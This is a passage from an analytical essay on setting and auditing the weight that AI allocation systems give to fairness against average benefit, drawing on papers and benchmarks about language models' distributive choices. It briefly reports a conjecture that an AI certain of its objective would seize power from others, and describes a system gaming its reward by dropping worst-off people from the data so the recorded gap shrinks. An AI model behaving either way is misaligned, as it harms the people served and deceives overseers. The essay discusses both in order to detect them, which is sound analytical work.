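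Tuning for the average reduces the benefit to the worst-off quarter by 14.6 per cent, while tuning for that quarter reduces the average benefit by only 5.4 per cent. If we measure regret in percentages, the regret rule supports the advice of Fan and colleagues to tune for a small share. Tuning for the worst-off 30 per cent loses at most about 3.5 per cent, whichever share turns out to be right.

The conclusion reverses when losses are measured in dollars. Tuning for everyone costs the worst-off quarter $78 each, and no other share loses more. Tuning for the worst-off 30 per cent lowers the overall average by $580. The regret rule would therefore select tuning for everyone.

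Choosing between percentages and dollars means taking a view about fairness. Per 100 people, moving from the last row of the table to the first gives the bottom 25 about $1,950 in total and costs the other 75 about $92,000. A reader who saw only the percentages would think that protecting the bottom quarter costs the others little. In dollars, the move is worthwhile only if a dollar counts about 47 times as much for the bottom quarter. That ratio isn't absurd, because the others earn over 40 times as much on average. If well-being rises with the logarithm of earnings, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

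The estimates are also uncertain. The $78 difference is less than twice the standard error of either figure used to calculate it, and Fan and colleagues leave a formal test of whether one policy beats another to future work. Tuning for a small share makes the estimates less certain, because fewer applicants' outcomes then contribute.

### Eckersley's case for an uncertain objective

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have one fixed objective at all. His main evidence comes from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several appealing principles in this field can't all be true. One of the proofs goes in a circle:

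1. Start with a small, very happy population. Make everyone in it happier, and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem to make things worse.
2. Bring everybody to the same level, slightly above that of the added people. If the added people are numerous enough, this doesn't seem worse either, since many gain and few lose.
3. Make everyone slightly happier, which is clearly better.
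4. The result is a huge population whose lives are still barely worth living, and by these steps it is better than the population at the start. But it seems that some very happy population must be at least as good as any population like that.

Any consistent ranking must reject at least one of these four judgements. Eckersley proposes that a system should spread its doubt among them. If it assigns probabilities to different rankings, the probabilities of rejecting each judgement must add up to at least 1, so at least one of those probabilities must be 1/4 or more. For a circle of n steps, 1/4 becomes 1/n. A system could instead leave some comparisons open, but it must leave at least two open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it.

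This argument doesn't apply directly to λ, because A, B and C affect the same people and mean − λ × gap ranks them without contradiction. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between goals such as well-being, freedom and fairness, and cites proofs that some fairness measures are incompatible, but he doesn't prove that every trade-off has this problem. His argument about responsibility applies more easily. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a system when people are very unsure and have reached no political consensus. Learning the objective from human feedback doesn't avoid this if the result still ranks every outcome.

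He also conjectures that a powerful AI system certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to take power away from others, since they might interfere, while an uncertain system would leave them alone unless they threatened a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and uncertainty alone may not change a system's behavior. A system that averages over λ from 0 to 0.3 behaves exactly like one that is certain λ is 0.15. They differ only if the uncertain system can learn more, for instance by asking people.

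### What it costs to ask people

Under one rule Eckersley suggests, the system takes the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. When every λ from 0 to 0.3 is equally likely, C has a 44 per cent chance of being best, A 33 per cent and B 22 per cent. The system therefore asks for supervision if the margin is 20 percentage points. If the margin is 5 points, it chooses C, even though B has a higher average score and beats C at 56 per cent of the weights. The rule depends on how often each policy is best, not on how much is lost when it isn't.

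Eckersley lists other responses to uncertainty, including doing nothing and choosing at random, and says that none is ideal. He doesn't estimate how much benefit or fairness they sacrifice, but the three policies allow a rough comparison. If doing nothing leaves both groups with no gain, it scores 0, while even A never scores below 3.6. Choosing at random, with each policy's chance equal to its probability of being best, scores 4.94 on average. That is about 0.11 less than always choosing B, but random choice ensures that no view about fairness is overruled every time.

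If the system could learn λ exactly, it would average 5.22 instead of B's 5.05. It can get most of this gain by asking people to choose between A and C and following their answer, which gives an average of 5.21. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the burden it creates, including any harm from the delay, is less than about 0.16 points of well-being per person. In an emergency ward, the burden could exceed this limit. For a lender that will use the answer in thousands of similar decisions, the burden per decision is tiny.

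People also make mistakes. If they pick the wrong policy more than about a quarter of the time, following them does worse than choosing B without asking. Participants in the repeated survey about kidney patients departed from their own usual answers often enough that an error rate near that is possible. But mistakes are probably most common when A and C are nearly tied, and picking the wrong one then does little harm.

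Eckersley adds that people often miss important ethical principles and may not question a decision-support tool enough. If a system recommends A before asking people for their views, their answers could mostly repeat its recommendation, so it should show them the results for both groups without recommending an option.

### Combining weights that differ

Now suppose three people have settled views, with weights of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.19, which selects C, while their median is 0.12, which selects B. Pairwise majority votes also select B, which beats each of A and C by two votes to one.

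Any two of these policies tie at a single λ, and everyone above that λ prefers the policy with the smaller gap. The person with the median weight is therefore always on the winning side of a majority vote, however extreme the others are. The same person has the median weight if we write the weights as w instead of λ.

Unlike the median, the mean takes into account how strongly each person feels, if the scores measure that. Adding up the three people's scores for each policy gives 13.44 for A, 14.79 for B and 15 for C, so C wins. If the system chose B instead, the person with a λ of 0.4 would lose 0.7 points, and the other two together would gain only 0.49.

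But a high λ may not mean a strong feeling. The formula gives people with high weights a wider range of scores, and so more influence on the total. If we rescale each person's scores to run from 0 for their least favourite policy to 1 for their favourite, B wins easily with a total of 2.27, against 1.29 for A and 1 for C.

The mean is also easier to manipulate, since anyone can move it by exaggerating. Capping answers at 0.3 would lower the mean to about 0.157 and select B, but then the choice of cap decides the outcome. For a small group choosing among a few policies, the median is usually safer. The median can still leave the same minority on the losing side every time, and a floor on each group's well-being may prevent that better than a different average would.

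### Letting participants shape the objective

*Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, FAccT 2024) derives the weight from the people who receive the benefits. A designer dividing goods among people would usually ask how much each person values each item, then maximise the total value. In the paper's method, each person also reports how much they dislike being behind others and how much they dislike being ahead. The designer subtracts penalties based on these dislikes from each person's benefit, then maximises the sum.

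With two people, if the first is ahead, the objective becomes

total benefit − (first person's dislike of being ahead + second person's dislike of being behind) × gap

The total is twice the mean, so this ranks options the same way as mean − λ × gap, with λ equal to the average of the two dislikes. If the first group reports 0.1 and the second reports 0.16, λ is 0.13 and the system chooses B, even though nobody specified λ.

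When the two dislikes add up to 0.2, and for as long as one person stays ahead, an item goes to the person behind if they value it at least two-thirds as much as the person ahead does. In the worst case, the share of total benefit lost this way grows in proportion to people's aversion to inequality, but not with the number of people. Shirali and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on strict fairness requirements, such as that nobody should envy anyone else's share. In the worst case, such requirements can destroy almost all of the total benefit as the group grows. This is a good argument for using a weight instead of a strict rule, at least when people's aversion is mild, as the paper assumes.

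The gain can be far larger than the loss if we count people's concerns about inequality as part of their welfare. This result is partly guaranteed, because the designer is maximising this measure and so can't make it worse.

One person can still lose a great deal even when the total barely changes. If somebody values every item very slightly more than everyone else does, maximising the total gives them nearly everything. Mild inequality aversion may lead to equal shares instead, and in a group of 100 that person could end up with about a hundredth of what they had. Shirali and colleagues suggest that the original allocation may be at fault, and most people would probably agree.

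The incentive to exaggerate is more worrying. If the second group reports a dislike of 0.3 instead of 0.16, λ rises to 0.2, the system chooses C, and the group gets 5 instead of 4. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to obtain honest answers and warn that participants could try to manipulate the system. Their results are theoretical, so we don't yet know how much real participants would exaggerate.

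### Voting on the policies

People could also skip the weights and vote on the policies. But the best way to count the votes depends on the social welfare function, as Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, show. Their voters rank the options without saying how strongly they feel, and the aim is to elect the option with the highest power mean of the voters' utilities. When there are many voters, the best method on average is to give a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking. For any finite p, the points for a position are the average of

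(u^p − 1)/p, or log u when p = 0

where u is the utility that a voter gets from the option they put in that position.

With three options and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can rescale the points so that first place is worth 1 and last place 0. Second place is then worth 0.5 at p = 1, which gives the Borda count, and about 0.67 at p = 0. As p falls further, the objective approaches concern for the worst-off voter alone. If utilities stay above some minimum, second place then becomes worth almost as much as first, so voters are in effect only voting against their least favourite option.

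In the earlier example with annotators, 60 per cent ranked the policies A, B, C and 40 per cent ranked them C, B, A. A gets 0.6 points per voter, C gets 0.4, and B gets whatever second place is worth, because every annotator ranked it second. With the same votes, A wins under the points for p = 1 and B wins under the points for p = 0, so whoever runs the election has to choose p first.

The proof assumes that voters' utilities are independent and that no option is more popular than another in advance. Two opposed camps don't fit these assumptions, and Armstrong and Mattei acknowledge that independence is unrealistic. They also simulated votes with 100 voters and 20 options, sometimes without these assumptions. Every standard voting rule did much worse than the best one in at least one setting. Randomised rules, such as choosing a random voter's favourite option, produced much less welfare.

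### Who may set the number

Kasy argues against leaving the choice to developers. He thinks private companies mainly maximise profit and so will voluntarily adopt a fairer objective only if it is also profitable. He wants workers, journalists, courts and regulators to put pressure on them from outside. He also values self-determination in itself and wants democratic control at many levels of society, not only through national elections.

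Developers can rightly reply that somebody has to choose a default, and that they know best which weights change what the system does. But they can know that the system switches from A to B at 0.1 without knowing which side of 0.1 is right. Outside experts have the same limitation. A health economist can estimate that moving from A to B lowers mean well-being by 0.5 points, but has no special authority on whether closing a gap of 5 is worth that loss.

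The people affected know what is at stake for them, but they also have a conflict of interest. If everyone votes for their own group, the larger group wins. It may also be unclear who belongs to either group. A hospital's policy affects current patients, future patients and the taxpayers who fund it. Kasy considers it difficult to decide whose welfare to count, including whether to count that of foreigners and future generations.

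A legislature can represent people who don't know that a system affects them, and its decisions bind companies that would rather not comply. But it can't study every system, and official weights can change when the government changes, as the American guidance on distributional weights did.

Control over λ also means little without control over the units of the gap, because a developer can change which policy a given λ selects by rescaling the gap. This supports Kasy's view that democratic control has to extend to the data and computing infrastructure behind a system.

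No single body has to make the whole decision. A legislature could specify a measure of well-being and require λ to be at least 0.11, which would rule out A. Experts could estimate what each remaining policy would do, and the developer could publish the results for both groups. A panel with equal numbers from each group, chaired by someone the policies don't affect, would then only have to decide whether closing the last gap of 3 is worth 0.5 points of mean well-being. People who wanted A would still lose, but they would know the legislature had ruled it out and could campaign to change the law.

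## Checking which weight the system applies

A designer can write λ = 0.15 into an objective and get a system that behaves as if λ were 0.08. An auditor can detect this by having the finished system choose between a higher mean and a smaller gap, then working out which weights fit its choices. This is the same reasoning used to infer weights from institutions' past decisions, except that the auditor designs the options.

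### The audit

The auditor can use the same search that is used in a survey, offering the system a choice between policy A (10 and 2) and an equal amount for both groups, then lowering that amount until the system switches to A. If λ = 0.15, the system should switch at 4.8.

Suppose the system chooses equality at 5.4 over A, but prefers A to equality at 5.2. The first choice means its λ is at least (6 − 5.4)/8 = 0.075, and the second means it is at most (6 − 5.2)/8 = 0.1. The intended weight is outside this range, so something has gone wrong. Testing the system on the three original policies would also have shown this, but less precisely. A system with a λ of 0.15 should choose B, and if it chooses A, the weight it applies is at most 0.1 and could be zero.

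These calculations assume that the system scores options using mean − λ × gap. To check this, the auditor repeats the search with B (7 and 4) as the unequal option. If λ is between 0.075 and 0.1, the system should switch between 5.2 and 5.28. If it switches at about 5.4 instead, the implied λ is only 0.03, and no single λ fits both results. A power mean with p = 0.5 fits both, because it gives A a value of 5.24 and B a value of 5.40.

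A few questions should have an obviously wrong answer, such as choosing 6 and 3 when 7 and 4 is available. If the system gets those wrong, it has misinterpreted the task, and its other answers don't reliably show which weight it applies.

The auditor then repeats each question several times in different words, with the options in both orders. Multiplying every outcome by ten shouldn't change the implied λ, since the mean and the gap both grow tenfold. Switching from clinic places to loans shouldn't change it either, if the designer meant one weight to cover both.

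Disguising some of the questions also helps. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to appeals for money, includes sets of appeals that are identical except for the claimant's name, which makes the purpose easy to guess. Other sets also vary the claimants' situations, which makes the purpose less obvious. The benchmark has 14 models rate claimants, rank them, and divide $10,000 among them, to check whether the three tasks produce consistent answers. An auditor of λ could do the same, because a system that rates a fair policy highly may still not choose it.

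The published result should be the range across all these versions. If one wording gives a weight of 0.075 to 0.1 and another gives 0.175 to 0.2, the system chooses A under the first and C under the second. Averaging the two ranges would suggest that it chooses B, which it does under neither wording.

### Why the system might choose A

If the system with an intended λ of 0.15 does choose A, the quickest way to narrow down the cause is to bypass its measurements and predictions by telling it exactly how much well-being each group would gain. If it still chooses A, the fault is in how it combines the figures. If it now chooses B, its own figures were wrong.

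The most likely fault in combining benefit and fairness is a mismatch of scales. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes such a mismatch in a simulation that scores economic planners on eleven components with arbitrary scales. In the three-policy example, code that halves the gap before multiplying it by λ reduces the effective weight to 0.075, and A beats B, 5.4 to 5.28. The auditor can confirm this fault by changing the λ setting. If the applied weight is always half the setting, the cause is almost certainly a unit error.

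Wrong figures can come from a poor proxy for well-being. Suppose a health system measures benefit by spending on care, and the first group's hospitals charge 50 per cent more for the same treatment. The system then records gains of 15 and 2 under A, and 10.5 and 4 under B. At λ = 0.15, A scores 6.55 and B scores 6.28, so A wins even though the system applies the intended weight correctly.

Errors in predicted benefit can have the same effect. If the system predicts that the second group will gain 3 under A instead of 2, A scores 5.45 and beats B's 5.05. The auditor can distinguish prediction errors from a poor proxy by comparing past predictions with later outcomes on the system's own measure. In the hospital example, the predictions of spending would be accurate, and the error would appear only when someone measured people's health.

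Training can also teach a system to exploit one term of the objective. A system that earns reward for a small gap might steer the second group's worst-off members out of the programme, so that they drop out of the data and the recorded gap shrinks without any change in the real one. To detect this, someone outside the project should measure well-being in both groups, including people who left, for several saved versions of the system. A poor proxy is usually wrong from the first version, whereas exploitation makes the recorded figures diverge from the independent ones as training continues.

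Finally, a system that must write its own allocation may never generate B as an option. According to their explanations, the models in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* gave each good in turn to whoever valued it most, which rarely leads to an equal result. The models also compared values incorrectly and misused definitions of fairness.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
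| Mismatched scales | Supply true gains and vary λ | Still chooses A; applied weight is a fixed multiple of the setting |
| Poor proxy | Measure well-being directly | Predictions of the proxy are right, but the proxy misstates well-being |
| Errors in predicted benefit | Compare predictions with later results | Predictions are wrong on the system's own measure |
| Exploiting one term | Measure several saved versions independently | Recorded and independent figures drift apart during training |
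| Failure to find the option | Offer a finished list | Picks B from the list but doesn't propose it |

More than one cause can be present, so the auditor should repeat the main test after each repair.

### How language models distribute things

Nobody sets a λ for most language models, so auditors have no intended value to compare the measured one with. Researchers instead compare the models with people or simple rules.

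*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* used ten problems from an experiment that Herreiner and Puppe published in 2007. Each problem is to find the fairest way to divide three to six goods, and sometimes money, among a few people who value the goods differently. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered every problem 100 times. On every problem, the models' answers differed significantly from those of Herreiner and Puppe's participants, who chose equal outcomes far more often.

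In one problem, a simple division gives three people goods that they value at 45, 40 and 45, and giving the 5 available units of money to the second person leaves everyone with 45. Among human participants, 55.1 per cent proposed this. GPT-4o did so in 8 per cent of its answers, Gemini in 2 per cent, and the other two models never did. The division with the highest total has a mean of about 46.7 but leaves one person with 95 and another with 5. Choosing the equal division instead lowers the mean by 1.67 points and closes a gap of 90, so anyone with a λ above about 0.02 should prefer it.

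Another part of the study suggests that a weight near zero may not explain the results for two of these models. When the models chose from a list of finished divisions, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, including this one. Claude picked it more than 70 per cent of the time in the other four. Both models apparently favoured an equal division when it was listed but failed to construct one themselves. Gemini and Llama hardly ever picked the equal division even from the list, and Gemini usually chose the one with the highest total, which fits a very low weight.

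The human answers aren't always a good target. In an example created for the study, two people can end up with 45 and 65, 80 and 40, 45 and 40, or 35 each. The equal division is worse for both people than 45 and 40, and only someone with a λ above 1.5, which is three times the highest sensible value for two groups, would choose it. In nine of the ten original problems, the most equal division could also be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. A designer who trained a model to match people's choices on such problems could end up with a system that wastes benefits.

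Instructions didn't reliably set the trade-off either. When the prompt assigned a persona that cares about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in about 17 per cent of its answers, and the other models did so less often.

### A benchmark for efficiency and equality

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 language models each assigned series of maths and factual questions to 12 smaller language models of very different ability, and received the results as they went along. The benchmark measures efficiency by correct answers relative to their cost, and fairness by 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient got. The score is the product of the two, averaged over 63 series of questions.

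| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: recipients with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning they put the group's output ahead of equality. The models distributed tasks much less evenly than random choice did, but an allocator that maximized only output should have come closer to an efficiency of 122, and no model exceeded 70. GPT-5-High was also worse than DeepSeek-V3-0324 on both measures. A low weight on fairness can't explain that, since giving up fairness should at least increase output.

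Errors in predicted benefit explain part of it. Each recipient started with a public rating of its general ability. The models that rank highest on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between chatbots, tended to keep relying on those ratings after the recipients' results contradicted them.

The trade-off was also easy to shift. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's explanations to one sentence reduced its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45 and raised its efficiency. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average, and by 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4, whose efficiency fell by 18 points. These figures don't convert into a λ for human well-being, because the recipients were programs and the fairness measure counted tasks. But a designer who adds "answer briefly" to a prompt should probably repeat the audit.

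### Tests on models from 2026

Newer tests come close to measuring the weight. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same questions as 150 human participants. Four pirates share ten items of treasure, and the model, playing one of them, answers that its share is acceptable or that it wants to swap. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, gave the same answer as the matched person 61 per cent of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller and older model, did so 67 per cent of the time.

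The models held more strictly to envy-freeness than people did. They also almost never accepted a swap that would help another pirate but leave them worse off, though some people did. With full information, the three models whose reasoning the researchers examined reasoned about their own payoff when asked about a swap, and about fair shares when asked whether the share was acceptable. A model judging its own share may reason differently from one dividing things among other people, so we can't infer a planner's λ from these answers.

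Further training on the human answers didn't help much. The two models that Han and colleagues trained learned to give the most common human answer, and their output did not reflect how much people disagreed. This gives auditors a reason to check the minority's cases separately, since a model can match most people on average and still treat every dissenting answer as wrong.

### Whether an implied weight means anything

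An implied λ is useful only if the choices behind it are reasonably consistent. The best-known evidence that they are comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world and looked for cycles, where a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and made up less than 1 per cent of sampled cases in the largest. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same link between capability and coherence when models chose between actual tasks, though it cites other work finding only moderate coherence.

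*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) disputes a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. When Khan and colleagues let the model answer "no preference", it did so for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, the ranking came back. In other tests, reversing the order of the answer options often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

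Both results could be right, because a model with a very slight preference or a fixed way of breaking ties would produce the same pattern. An auditor should therefore allow "no preference" as an answer to some questions. If a system is indifferent between A and any equal amount from 4.6 to 5.4, its λ could be anywhere from 0.075 to 0.175, and that range includes weights that select each of the three policies. But a deployed system usually has to choose, so its forced answers still matter to the people it affects.

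A lack of cycles is also a weak test, because a model can give one consistent ranking under one wording and a different one under another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested numerical answers. They described a person's tastes to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then asked what the person would pay for single items and, separately, what price change would make two offers equally good. No model gave answers that all fitted a single set of values. The typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments but 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

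The same check works for λ. At λ = 0.15, A is as good as a gain of 4.8 for everyone, and B is as good as a gain of 5.05 for everyone. If the auditor then asks how much A would have to add to both groups' gains to match B, the answer should be 0.25. An error of 5 per cent in either of the first two answers would be about as large as that difference, so direct numerical questions are a poor way to separate close options. An audit should check whether the system's choices satisfy basic conditions of consistency before it estimates λ, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does before estimating models' aversion to risk.

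Consistent answers to a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to behaviour on other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to seven models' choices, and the rankings predicted 94 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, abstracts and other texts, and promised that a winning entry would bring about an outcome the model ranked either high or low. Judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better text 77 per cent of the time. The study tested whether preferred outcomes work as incentives, not how models choose allocations, but its results are a good reason to audit a system on its real task.

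*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates how much weight language models give to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from standard economic questionnaires didn't consistently predict behaviour in three games about shared resources, but behavioural models fitted to one game helped predict behaviour in the others. The method also estimates mistakes, such as looking only one round ahead, which an auditor could otherwise confuse with selfishness.

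An implied weight can be meaningful for one version of a system doing one kind of task, under the range of wordings expected in use. If the switch point stays between the same two thresholds across those wordings, the designer can rely on it. The evidence doesn't support assigning a language model a single λ across versions, tasks and wordings.

### When to retune

A change in the population can alter the system's choice even if nobody's values change. The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.167 assume two groups of equal size. If the first group makes up a share s of the population, then at λ = 0.15 A scores 0.8 + 8s, B scores 3.55 + 3s, and C still scores 5. The system chooses B only while s is between about 48 and 55 per cent, switching to A above that range and to C below it. The designer can work out these limits in advance and set an alert for when s approaches them.

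Someone then has to decide whether the switch is desirable. If the first group grows to 60 per cent, the move to A reflects the fact that more people now gain from it, but the second group's gain falls from 4 to 2 because its members became a minority. People who chose B to protect that group would probably want a higher λ.

Adding an option can make a more precise weight necessary. If a policy that gives everyone 5.1 becomes available, the system still selects B at λ = 0.12 but selects the new policy at λ = 0.15, so a designer who set λ by asking people to choose among A, B and C has to ask again.

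Public judgments change too, and a system can slow that change down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose personal AI assistants learn their values and also influence them. At each step, the assistant's estimate becomes

(1 − r) × old estimate + r × the person's current value

where r is how fast it learns. If r is 0.1 and someone's λ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the estimate takes about seven steps to get halfway. Meanwhile, the assistant pulls the person back towards its outdated estimate. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even when both have lost touch with changed conditions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this could lock in old values. Their results come from equations and simulations, so how strong the effect would be in real life is unknown.

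A designer can guard against it by repeating the original survey at fixed intervals and including people who don't use the system. A small change in the result doesn't justify retuning, because individuals' answers vary from week to week. If the estimate moves from 0.15 to 0.16, B remains the right choice. If it reaches 0.18 and a second survey confirms that value, the system should switch to C.
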